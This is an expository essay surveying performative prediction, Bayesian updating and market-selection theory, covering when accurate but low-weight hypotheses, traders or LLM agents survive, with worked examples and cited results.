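# Do accurate but low-influence components survive in learning systems whose outputs shape their data?

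## The question and the terms it needs

Many learning systems consist of parts that compete for influence over a shared output. A market pools its traders' bets, a Bayesian forecaster averages several hypotheses, some neural networks send each input to a few of their many internal experts, and a language model spreads probability over possible answers. Much of the learning in such a system consists of moving influence from parts that do badly to parts that do well. This process is easy to follow when the system cannot affect its data, but harder when its output changes the data, because the most influential parts then help determine the outcomes on which the system later scores all its parts.

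Suppose a local newspaper publishes, every Monday, the probability that the town's filling stations will run out of petrol that week. A program calculates this number as a weighted average of two hypotheses. Hypothesis A puts the chance of a shortage at 20%, and hypothesis B puts it at 10%. Before the newspaper began publishing the forecast, records showed a shortage in one week out of five, so A looks like the better hypothesis, but the program starts with a weight of only 1% on A and 99% on B. The newspaper therefore publishes 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.101, or about 10%. A forecast of 20% would have led some readers to fill their tanks early, which can itself empty a station, or led the wholesaler to send an extra lorry, which would have prevented the shortage. Either way, the published number affects whether shortages happen, so the weeks now used to compare A and B differ from the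 earlier weeks that favoured A. Will A's influence on the forecast grow, stay at 1%, or shrink?

### Weights and how they move

A component is any part of a learning system that competes for influence on the output, such as a trader, a hypothesis, an expert or subnetwork inside a neural network, or a candidate answer. Its weight is its share of that influence, so the weights add up to one. A trader's weight is its share of total wealth. A hypothesis's weight is its posterior probability, the probability that the forecaster gives it after the evidence so far. An expert's weight is the probability that the network sends an input to it, and an answer's weight is the probability that the model produces it.

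Bayes' rule moves the weights of hypotheses by multiplication. After an outcome $x$, the forecaster multiplies each weight $w_i$ by the likelihood $p_i(x)$, the probability that hypothesis $i$ gave to $x$, and divides by the total:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the whole mixture assigned to $x$, so a hypothesis gains weight exactly when it assigned the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did. If the petrol runs out in the first week, A's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.20 / 0.101 ≈ 0.0198. If it does not, the weight falls to 0.01 × 0.80 / 0.899 ≈ 0.0089.

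It often helps to take logarithms. The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A shortage costs A a loss of 1.61 and B a loss of 2.30; a quiet week costs A 0.22 and B 0.11. Each week Bayes' rule shifts the logarithm of the ratio between two weights by the difference between the two losses. The average of that shift depends on relative entropy, the expected extra log loss from forecasting with a distribution $q$ when $p$ is true:

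$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If shortages came in 20% of weeks regardless of what the newspaper printed, B would lose on average 0.044 more per week than A. At that rate, the 99 to 1 odds against A would become even after roughly a hundred weeks.

Lloyd (2025), in *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, gives the general form. The logarithm of a component's weight grows at an average rate equal to the relative entropy from the truth to the mixture's forecast, minus the relative entropy from the truth to the component's own forecast. For A in the first week, this is 0.043 − 0. Lloyd studies a population of organisms, and the resemblance to natural selection is exact. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, showed that Bayes' rule has the same form as the replicator equation of evolutionary biology,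 with likelihood in place of fitness. Shalizi also noted that Bayesian updating is an especially simple case, because a hypothesis's fitness does not depend on how common it is. This is no longer true when a forecast affects its own target. The outcome then depends on the published number, which depends on the weights, so a hypothesis's expected likelihood depends on the weights too.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

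The causal influence of a prediction on the thing predicted is usually called performativity. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated it with a parable in which a false rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money from a sound bank, and the withdrawals ruin it. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect the comet. A footnote mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because of how it changes behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would disturb the economy it described. They add the current example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and shows it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Their other example is a traffic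 service that predicts an empty road and so sends drivers to it.

Feedback is the effect of a system's output on the outcomes or data it later learns from. It is self-fulfilling when it moves outcomes towards the forecast and self-defeating when it moves them away. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) tests for the self-fulfilling kind by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different reality. A teacher's high opinion of a pupil passes this test if a low opinion would have led to worse teaching and worse marks, but not if the pupil would have done well regardless.

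In simple cases, we can measure self-fulfilling feedback by its strength, λ, which is the share of the outcome's probability that the forecast sets, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the underlying rate of petrol shortages is 20%, the newspaper publishes 10.1%, and λ is 0.5, the actual probability of a shortage is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.101, or about 15%, which neither A nor B gives.

Most of the theory of scoring forecasts leaves out cases where a forecast affects the event it predicts. Log loss is a proper score, which means that a forecaster minimises expected loss by reporting the true probabilities, but this holds only if the report cannot affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

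### Two senses of "accurate"

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turned the bank run into a formula. A newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that a certain bank will suffer a run, readers react, and the actual probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

If the newspaper publishes 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the second term is zero and the forecast is exactly right. Any other number is wrong once published.

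Suppose the published number is a weighted average of hypotheses. One gives 0.1 and holds 62.5% of the weight, another gives 0.9 and holds 37.5%, and a third gives 0.355 and holds a weight too small to matter. The newspaper publishes 0.4, and the chance of a run is 0.355 by the formula.

| Forecast of the hypothesis | Chance of a run while the newspaper publishes 0.4 | Expected log loss then | Chance of a run if the newspaper published this hypothesis instead | Expected log loss then |
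|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.65 | 0.304 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.355 | 1.52 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

A component is accurate in place when it gives the true probabilities of what happens under the present system. It is accurate if in charge when it gives the probabilities that would be true if the whole system followed it. The hypothesis that gives 0.355 is accurate in place but would stop being accurate if the newspaper adopted it. The other two are very inaccurate in place, but either would be exactly right if in charge.

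Without feedback the two senses coincide, but with feedback "the accurate hypothesis" is ambiguous. This matters because Bayes' rule uses only the losses in place. The hypothesis that gives 0.9 loses weight because of its loss of 1.52, and the 0.33 it would have had in charge never enters the calculation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a model's loss on the data it would itself bring about equals its loss on the present data plus the change in loss from moving to the new data. Here that is 0.33 = 1.52 − 1.19, up to rounding. They call reducing the first term learning and reducing the second steering. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, which makes it the counterpart for trained models of a forecast that comes true when published.

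Accuracy in place also changes with the weights. If the newspaper moved from 0.4 to 0.355, the chance of a run would fall to 0.304, and the hypothesis that had just been right would be too high. Accuracy if in charge does not depend on the present weights, but more than one hypothesis can have it. The hypotheses that give 0.1 and 0.9 both qualify, with the same expected loss, although bank runs are nine times as frequent when the second is in charge. Merton described the problem this creates for anyone judging by results: "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof".

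Neither sense guarantees that a forecast is useful or scores well. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never one that comes true when published. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of forecasts that match the resulting outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variance, so they don't help tell one case from another.

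The theory of online learning, in which a learner chooses repeatedly and sees the results as it goes, makes a similar distinction. Its standard measure is regret, the learner's cumulative loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that this comparison is odd when the environment reacts to the learner, because the fixed choice's loss is calculated using the environment's reactions to what the learner actually did. In the paper's example, a learner keeps choosing an action to which the environment responds by making every action equally bad. Its regret stops growing because every alternative looks just as bad, but it has learned nothing about how to choose. The paper proposes policy regret instead, which calculates each alternative's loss using the reactions that alternative would have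 provoked.

### Full and partial scoring

A system can reduce a component's influence only by using evidence it collects about that component, and systems differ in how much they collect. Under full scoring, the system scores every component on every outcome. Hypothesis A, with its 1%, gives a probability each week, as B does, and the system scores both against that week's events. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of an investor who buys one stock and can see the prices of all the others at the end of the day. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes the standard method for this setting, exponential weights, which multiplies a component's weight by a fixed factor for every unit of payoff, whether or not the learner chose that component.

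Under partial scoring, the system scores or trains only the component it used. The method in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) picks one of several language models to answer each prompt. It asks for feedback on a model only after using it a set number of times, so models it chooses more often get more feedback. To offset this, the method ranks each model by an optimistic estimate, the upper end of the range consistent with its record, so that a short record alone does not lower a model's rank.

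Even full scoring measures only accuracy in place. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that after deploying a model, a learner can compute the loss of every other model on the resulting data. To see the data that another model would have produced, someone has to deploy that model.

Components also differ in whether they can change. Hypothesis A gives 20% every week, and a low weight does not make it less accurate. In Shalizi's evolutionary terms, Bayesian updating is selection without variation. An expert inside a neural network usually starts untrained and improves only through the inputs it receives, so if the network sends it few inputs, it can stay inaccurate and therefore keep receiving few. For such a component, "accurate" has to mean that it would become accurate with enough training. This difference matters under partial scoring, because a lack of data harms the system's estimate of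 a fixed component but harms the accuracy of a component that must learn.

### What can happen to a component

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, define survival for traders, and the definition carries over to weights in general. A component survives if its weight stays above some positive level for ever, and it vanishes if its weight tends to zero. Low regret is no substitute for this test, since in their model a trader whose regret grows only logarithmically can still vanish. An accurate component that starts small can meet one of five fates:

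- It takes over, and its weight tends to one.
- It survives beside others, with enough weight to show in the output.
- It survives without influence. This can happen where weight and output come apart, as in an agent that acts only on its most probable hypothesis: a rival with 30% of the probability changes nothing the agent does.
- It vanishes because it scored worse. The system tested it, and its rivals gave more probability to what happened.
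- It loses influence for lack of data. The system seldom used it, so seldom scored or trained it, and its weight sank or stayed near zero without a fair comparison.

The last two can look identical in a record of the weights. One way to tell them apart is to make the system score or train the neglected component on the same data as its rivals and see whether its weight recovers. This still tests the component only in its low-influence role. Researchers can find out whether it would have been accurate if it guided the system's outputs only by having the system follow it for a while.

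## A market whose traders cannot influence the outcome

The simplest system to analyse is a market in which traders bet on events their bets cannot affect, such as next month's rainfall. Here the accurate component with little influence is a well-informed trader with little money. Economists have long expected such a trader to grow rich. Under their market selection hypothesis, competitive markets move wealth towards traders with accurate beliefs until those beliefs set the prices.

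*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces the idea to a dispute about firms. Critics had objected that managers lack the information needed to maximise profits. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 replied that competition favours firms that happen to act like profit maximisers. Such a firm will, in Friedman's words, "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while other firms shrink. Alchian added that survival depends on a firm's profits relative to those of its rivals. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the argument to financial forecasts. Traders who consistently forecast better than average would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", which would bring prices closer to true values.

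### Wealth as posterior weight

In the standard model, one of a fixed list of outcomes occurs each round. Outcome $s$ has a true probability $q(s)$, which never changes and does not depend on prices. For every outcome there is an Arrow security (after the economist Kenneth Arrow), a claim that pays one unit of wealth if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Total wealth is one unit, and the market supplies one unit of each security. Trader $n$ has wealth $w_n$, invests all of it, and spends a fraction $\alpha_n(s)$ on the security for outcome $s$. The price of a security is then the total amount that traders spend on it:

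$$p(s) = \sum_n w_n\,\alpha_n(s)$$

If outcome $s$ occurs, trader $n$ owns $w_n\,\alpha_n(s)/p(s)$ units of the winning security, each worth one unit of wealth. The trader's new wealth is therefore

$$w_n' = \frac{w_n\,\alpha_n(s)}{p(s)}$$

A trader that wants the logarithm of its wealth to grow as fast as possible on average should divide its wealth according to its beliefs. If it gives an outcome a probability of 60%, it should spend 60% of its wealth on the security for that outcome. The price doesn't affect this choice, because log growth is $\ln \alpha_n(s) - \ln p(s)$ and a trader that takes prices as given can change only the first term.

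When all traders bet their beliefs, the price of each security is the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities they give to its outcome. The equation for new wealth is then Bayes' rule, with wealth as the posterior weight, a trader's belief as the likelihood, and the price as the forecast of the whole mixture. Blume and Easley write that "the market is a Bayesian learner". The market updates as money moves between traders, even if no trader ever changes their beliefs.

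To find out who wins, compare two traders. Both face the same price, so it cancels from the ratio of their wealths:

$$\frac{w_n'}{w_m'} = \frac{\alpha_n(s)}{\alpha_m(s)}\cdot\frac{w_n}{w_m}$$

If their beliefs are constant, the law of large numbers gives the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of this ratio after $T$ rounds:

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{w_n(T)}{w_m(T)} \;\longrightarrow\; D(q\,\|\,\alpha_m) - D(q\,\|\,\alpha_n)$$

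The trader whose beliefs have the smaller relative entropy from the truth gains on the other at a steady average rate, which doesn't depend on either trader's wealth. Because traders cannot influence the outcome, a trader's accuracy stays the same however rich or poor they become.

Take a market on a single yes-or-no event that happens 60% of the time. One trader believes 0.6 and starts with 0.1% of the wealth. A rival believes 0.5 and holds the other 99.9%. The opening price of the "yes" security is 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5001. After a "yes", the accurate trader's share rises to about 0.12%, and after a "no" it falls to about 0.08%. The average gain in the log ratio is

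$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.0201$$

nats a round (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). The starting ratio is 1 to 999, and ln 999 is 6.91, so the two traders reach parity after about 6.91 / 0.0201 ≈ 343 rounds. Little seems to happen for most of that time. On the average path the accurate trader still holds only 9% after 230 rounds, and the price has moved only to 0.509. By round 460 it holds 91%.

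Starting poor delays the accurate trader but does not threaten its survival. It would reach parity after 228 rounds if it started with 1% of the wealth, and after 686 if it started with one part in a million. Luck matters more in the short run. By round 343 the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the accurate trader could easily hold anything from 2% to 98% of the wealth. The drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random swings grow only with its square root, so by round 1,000 the accurate trader has about a 2% chance of still being behind.

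Average profit is a poor guide to which traders survive. Suppose the price of "yes" is 0.5 and its true probability is 0.6. A reckless trader who puts 90% of its money on "yes" and the rest on "no" earns 16% a round on average, while a trader who puts 60% on "yes", matching the true probability, earns 4%. But the reckless trader loses four-fifths of its wealth whenever the answer is "no". Its log wealth changes by −0.29 a round on average, so over many rounds its wealth typically shrinks by about a quarter per round. The difference between average profit and average log growth is also central to a dispute about noise traders, people who trade on false or irrelevant information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational ones, because their unpredictability creates a risk that deters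 others from betting against them. Blume and Easley reply that survival depends on expected log returns, so higher expected returns do not establish it.

Selection among fixed beliefs is also limited in the long run by the accuracy of the best belief. If no trader is right, the one closest to the truth in relative entropy takes over, and the price converges to that trader's mistaken belief. This can make a good price worse. Suppose the truth is still 0.6, but the two traders believe 0.5 and 0.7 and start with equal wealth, so the opening price is exactly 0.6. The relative entropies are 0.0201 and 0.0226, so the first trader eventually takes all the money and the price settles at 0.5. This takes a long time because the gap is so small that chance has a larger effect than the gap for nearly 30,000 rounds.

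### Traders who learn

Real traders revise their beliefs. Easley and colleagues extended the analysis to traders who learn, and found that a trader can converge on the truth and still vanish. They measured learning by regret, which here compares a trader's cumulative log loss with that of the best constant division of its money in hindsight. That benchmark is the same for everyone in the market, so it cancels when we compare two traders, just as the price did:

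$$\ln\frac{w_n(T)}{w_m(T)} = R_m(T) - R_n(T) + \ln\frac{w_n(0)}{w_m(0)}$$

The equation holds exactly at every time $T$, so a trader survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. A regret that is small compared with the number of rounds is not enough, and neither is one that grows at the same rate as a rival's but with a larger coefficient.

Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret. If the event happens in 63 of the first 100 rounds, the best division in hindsight was 63 to 37, which no one could have known in advance. Easley and colleagues calculated that, however long trading continues, this unavoidable regret averages about $(S-1)/2$ nats for $S$ outcomes, or half a nat for a yes-or-no event.

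A Bayesian trader with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth does almost as well as one who knows the truth from the start. Its wealth evolves as if it had initially split its money into separate accounts, one for each hypothesis, in proportion to their prior probabilities, and each account then bet independently. The trader can therefore never be poorer than the account that follows the true hypothesis. If it gave the truth a prior probability of only 0.1%, it will always have at least a thousandth of what it would have had by knowing the truth from the start. A low initial weight on the truth, whether in a trader's beliefs or in the market, therefore permanently lowers the level of wealth but not its long-run growth rate.

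In a simulation of two such Bayesians, Easley and colleagues gave one a uniform prior over three hypotheses and the other a uniform prior over the same three plus a fourth. The event's true probability, 0.7, was among the hypotheses of both traders. Both survived, and the trader with fewer hypotheses kept the lead it gained in the early rounds. Their wealth should settle at a ratio of about 4 to 3, because their priors on the truth were one third and one quarter.

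Other learners do worse. A Bayesian who considers every probability between 0 and 1, instead of a short list, has regret that grows like half the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$. Standard no-regret methods, which assume nothing about how outcomes arise, guarantee logarithmic or square-root growth. These learners' forecasts approach the truth, but the Bayesian's wealth relative to a rival with constant regret still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so every hundredfold increase in the number of rounds cuts it tenfold. Relative wealth shrinks faster when a trader has more quantities to estimate. In Blume and Easley (2006), *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, the market selects among Bayesians who can all learn the truth, and favors those who consider a smaller space of possibilities.

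A Bayesian has this advantage only if one of its hypotheses is true. If all of them are slightly wrong, it quickly converges on the nearest one, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. Its share of wealth shrinks toward zero against any learner whose regret grows more slowly. If the nearest hypothesis is off by ε, Easley and colleagues put the expected survival time on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds against a rival with constant regret, and $1/\varepsilon^4$ against one whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. With an error of one percentage point, the second figure comes to about 25 million rounds. A trader with a nearly correct belief can therefore dominate a market for as long as the market exists, which limits how far the theorem applies to actual markets.

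Small mistakes in updating are also fatal in the long run. In one version, the Bayesian considers the correct hypothesis but in each round gives its past evidence slightly too much or too little weight, by a fraction η in either direction with equal chance. The errors average to zero, but they multiply, so one error up and one down leave a factor of $(1+\eta)(1-\eta) = 1-\eta^2$. This is less than one, so old evidence fades. With η at 10%, a past observation typically loses half of its influence after about 140 rounds. The Bayesian's beliefs never settle, and Easley and colleagues proved that its regret grows linearly. Their proof gives no rate, and for very small errors the loss per round could be tiny.

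#### Keeping small weights alive

A perfect Bayesian has a different weakness if the truth changes. Suppose a trader has two hypotheses, that an event's probability is 0.6 or that it is 0.5, and the event happens 60% of the time for 10,000 rounds. The log odds against 0.5 reach about 201 nats. If the true probability then switches to 0.5, the log odds fall by an average of only 0.0204 nats a round, and the trader needs almost another 10,000 rounds to return to even odds. It forecasts badly for most of those rounds because its success in learning the old probability left the newly accurate hypothesis with almost no weight.

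Easley and colleagues proposed a small change to Bayes' rule. After the ordinary update in round $t$, the trader adds $1/t^2$ to the weight of each of its $K$ hypotheses and rescales the total to one:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \frac{\tilde\lambda_k + t^{-2}}{1 + K\,t^{-2}}$$

where $\tilde\lambda_k$ is the weight after the ordinary update. At round 10,000 this keeps the losing hypothesis at a weight of at least about one in a hundred million. That sounds negligible, but its log odds are only about −18, and it can recover in roughly 900 rounds instead of 10,000. The cost stays small because the sum of $1/t^2$ over all rounds is finite, so the trader gives away only a limited amount of weight in total. If the truth never changes, regret remains bounded by a constant with high probability. If it changes a fixed number of times, regret grows only logarithmically.

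The weak hypothesis still vanishes if it stays wrong, since the added weight itself tends to zero, but its weight falls as a power of time instead of exponentially. The method does not help a trader whose list of hypotheses never contained the truth. Easley and colleagues suggest that such a trader follow Bayes' rule while running a no-regret learner without trading on its forecasts, and switch to it permanently if the Bayesian forecasts fall too far behind. They set the threshold to grow slightly faster than $\sqrt{t}$, so that bad luck alone will seldom trigger a switch.

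Their simulations show that short-run and long-run results can differ greatly. In a market with a true probability of 0.7, a Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its rival considered 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 and used UCB, a standard method that in each round backs the hypothesis with the highest optimistic estimate. Each started with half of the wealth. Over the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian still held at least half of the wealth about half of the time, even though its list did not include the truth. In the second half of a million-round run, the rival held almost all of the wealth almost all of the time. When both lists included the truth, the Bayesian drove the UCB learner out instead. Two UCB learners with lists of different lengths ended up with roughly equal wealth, because their continued random exploration erased an early lead that two Bayesians would have preserved.

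### Where selection fails without feedback

The result for fixed beliefs depends on three conditions, which Blume and Easley (2010) list in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*: traders can bet on every outcome, they discount the future equally, and total consumption stays within bounds. None of these conditions concerns whether forecasts affect events.

Discounting matters because wealth grows through saving as well as through good bets. A trader with logarithmic utility and a discount factor β consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each round and invests the rest. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

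$$\ln\beta_i - D(q\,\|\,\alpha_i)$$

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. In the example above, the accurate trader has an advantage of 0.0201. If it reinvests 95% of its wealth each round and its mistaken rival reinvests 97%, the rival's advantage in saving is ln(0.97/0.95) ≈ 0.0208, which is larger, so the accurate trader vanishes. The price then converges to 0.5, even though the market included an accurate trader from the beginning.

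If several traders tie for the highest index, their shares of wealth can keep fluctuating. When the tied traders are equally patient, and therefore equally accurate, those with different beliefs take turns holding almost all the wealth. Each trader's share comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often, but it neither converges to zero nor stays above a fixed positive level. Prices move with these shifts in wealth. With at least four outcomes and unequal patience, prices can stay away from the true probabilities even when one of the tied traders is accurate.

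#### Traders who cannot place the right bet

In an incomplete market, some outcomes have no security that would let a trader bet on them separately. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives a deliberately artificial example. Two traders save by buying the same asset from a third. One knows that it will double their money each period, and the other believes it will triple it. There is no security with which the accurate trader could bet that the other is wrong, so all each can do is decide how much to save. With the preferences in the example, optimism makes the mistaken trader save more. The accurate trader's share of the pair's wealth after $t$ periods is

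$$\frac{1}{1 + (3/2)^{\,t-1}}$$

which begins at one half and falls to 2.5% by the tenth period. The accurate trader does not lose a single bet. It is simply consuming while the other accumulates. If the market had a security that paid in only one of the two states, and neither trader completely ruled out the other's view, the accurate trader could profit from the disagreement and the usual result would return.

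This does not require such careful construction, either. Beker and Chattopadhyay found that incomplete markets can eliminate the more patient trader or the one with more accurate beliefs, and that in other cases both traders survive. Rapid economic growth can have a similar effect even in complete markets, because the survival index then depends on traders' attitudes to consuming now or later as well as on their beliefs.

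#### Influence without wealth

Friedman's argument assumes that traders who lose their money also lose their influence on prices. This is true by construction for Arrow securities that pay out at the end of the round, but it can fail for an asset that pays far in the future. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) shows this for a stock that pays a single dividend at the end of a long horizon.

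One trader in the model knows how fast the expected dividend grows, and the other is too pessimistic. With logarithmic utility, the pessimist always vanishes as the horizon becomes longer. But it holds bets that would make it rich again if the economy collapsed. A collapse is very unlikely, but wealth would be so valuable in one that even a remote chance of it has a large effect on the current stock price. The pessimist's beliefs therefore affect that price through states of the world that will almost certainly never occur.

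In a numerical example with a horizon of 400 periods, dividends grow at 12% a period and the pessimist expects them to shrink by about 1%. After 100 periods the accurate trader almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth. Yet over a wide range of likely conditions the stock's volatility is about 0.90, five times the 0.18 it would be with either trader alone in the market. In this example the pessimist's influence lasts for about the first third of the horizon, whatever its length. Kogan, Ross and colleagues later traced such effects on prices to fluctuations in traders' shares of consumption rather than the size of those shares. Wealth therefore measures influence reliably in the simple betting market but can badly understate it elsewhere.

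#### When luck is certain to favour someone

With very many traders, some will be lucky. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences. If 1,024 traders each bet on a different one, one of them will predict every toss and beat a trader who correctly gave heads a probability of one half each time. Defenders of noise traders have similarly argued that most of them fail but a lucky few grow rich enough to sustain the group. Blume and Easley object that this argument depends on the order of two limits. Any fixed number of traders with mistaken beliefs, however large, will all be ruined after enough rounds. The argument works only if the number of traders goes to infinity before the number of rounds does.

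Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, studies a market with infinitely many traders. An urn starts with one red and one white ball. In each round someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn, so they always know the true probability of red. Unskilled traders never look, and each believes that the probability of red is constant, which is wrong because it changes with every draw. Together, their beliefs cover every number between 0 and 1.

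The skilled traders can nevertheless vanish. The urn produces sequences with the same probabilities as a procedure that picks a probability of red at random, with all values equally likely, and then draws every ball with that probability. Whatever sequence occurs, some unskilled trader's fixed belief matches its long-run frequency of red. Together, the unskilled traders assign every sequence the same probability as the skilled ones do, so the skilled group has no advantage in accuracy. The groups again differ in how much they save. If traders are less averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies, each unskilled trader saves more because it expects high returns on the sequences it believes in. With a risk-aversion coefficient of one half, the skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

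Prices still become accurate. The traders who survive are those whose beliefs happened to match the sequence, and as they gain wealth, the price follows the evidence. Massari's result shows that prices can become accurate even if accurate traders don't survive, although the market selection hypothesis usually links the two. The result relies on a continuum of beliefs, because with a finite number of trader types, the chance that an unskilled one stays lucky forever is zero.

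### When something other than accuracy pays

In all of these models, traders profit from being right, even if other things matter too. Two papers from October 2026 change that relationship.

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) divides traders into a disciplined type and a type that relies on emotion and rules of thumb. A type's share grows when it performs better than average, and performance depends directly on the mix. Disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, so they do best when they are rare. The others benefit from the steadier prices that disciplined traders create. In the paper's numerical example, disciplined traders' performance is 1.6 − $x$ and the others' is 1 + 0.6$x$, where $x$ is the share of disciplined traders. The two are equal at $x$ = 0.375. The disciplined share moves to 37.5% and stays there, whether it starts at 0.1% or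 99%.

In the second example the interaction is the opposite, and each type harms the other. The disciplined type's performance is x and that of the others is 0.6 − 0.6x. These are again equal at 0.375, but this is now a tipping point. The disciplined traders take over if they start above it and vanish if they start below it. A disciplined type that starts at 0.1% therefore dies out, although it would do very well if it were common.

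In the Arrow market, the mix of traders affects everyone through the same price, so its effect cancels when we compare them. Zhang's equations instead assume that the mix changes the gap between the types. The paper derives the consequences of that assumption, but it doesn't model how prices form or use data on actual traders, so it does not show how often either case occurs. It also considers cheaper algorithmic trading. In the first example, removing the disciplined traders' extra cost of 0.4 raises their final share from 37.5% to 62.5%. They would take over completely only if their costs fell at least 0.6 below those of the other type.

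*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental market that did not always reward accuracy. Twenty agents, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token, or piece of text, they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. A third version had no payments and removed two agents at random each round.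 Each version ran ten times for 25 rounds.

| What the market charged for | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Nothing | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payments explain the direction of both changes. Where mistakes cost 500, an agent needs to be right 80% of the time to break even, and one that is right 37% of the time loses about 215 units a round. Where tokens cost money, an agent that works through the problem in 443 tokens loses 343 units a round and goes bankrupt in the third. Agents whose prompts told them to answer silently lasted longer. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so when the market removed agents that wrote a lot, it also removed accurate ones.

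Selection may not explain the whole rise to 94%. Average accuracy also rose in the version without payments, although Pilgrim and colleagues ran it only ten times and the change was not statistically significant. They could not rule out that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, which encourages more careful work. But final accuracy was significantly higher when mistakes cost money, and the fall to 10% happened despite any such tendency.

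The agents could not have planned this, since nobody told them the payment rules or their results. They also did not trade with one another, so the experiment is closer to an evolutionary algorithm than to a financial market. The prompts changed as they spread, unlike the fixed beliefs in an Arrow market. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the agents at the end descended from just one of the twenty original prompts, the other lines having disappeared within 25 rounds.

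## A Bayesian mixture that forecasts events its forecast affects

A Bayesian mixture follows the same equation as the betting market, so the results for traders with fixed beliefs also apply to the mixture's hypotheses, as long as forecasts do not affect events. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* states explicitly that its bounds on a mixture's loss require the forecaster's decisions not to influence the environment. Two hypotheses and one yes-or-no event are enough to show what changes when forecasts do affect events.

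Suppose a ticket website publishes, every week, the probability that Saturday's concert will sell out. If nobody saw a forecast, 70% of concerts would sell out. Hypothesis A gives a probability of 0.7 and starts with a weight of 1%. Hypothesis B gives 0.3 and starts with 99%. People who see a high number hurry to book, so a high forecast makes a sell-out more likely. If $q$ is the probability without feedback (0.7), $m$ the published forecast and λ the feedback strength, the actual probability of a sell-out is

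$$r = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,m$$

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this kind of feedback "drift", because the event's probability moves towards the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use an equivalent formula in their simulations with two outcomes.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts

If A's weight is $w$, the website publishes $m = 0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w$. Substituting this into the formula gives

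$$r = 0.7 - 0.4\,\lambda\,(1-w)$$

A sell-out multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a week without one divides them by the same number. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by $(2r-1)\ln(7/3)$ a week on average, and A gains whenever sell-outs are more likely than not. That requires $0.4\lambda(1-w) < 0.2$, or

$$\lambda\,(1-w) < \tfrac12$$

The left-hand side is the feedback strength multiplied by B's weight. If λ is below one half, the condition holds even when B has all the weight, so A can recover from any starting point.

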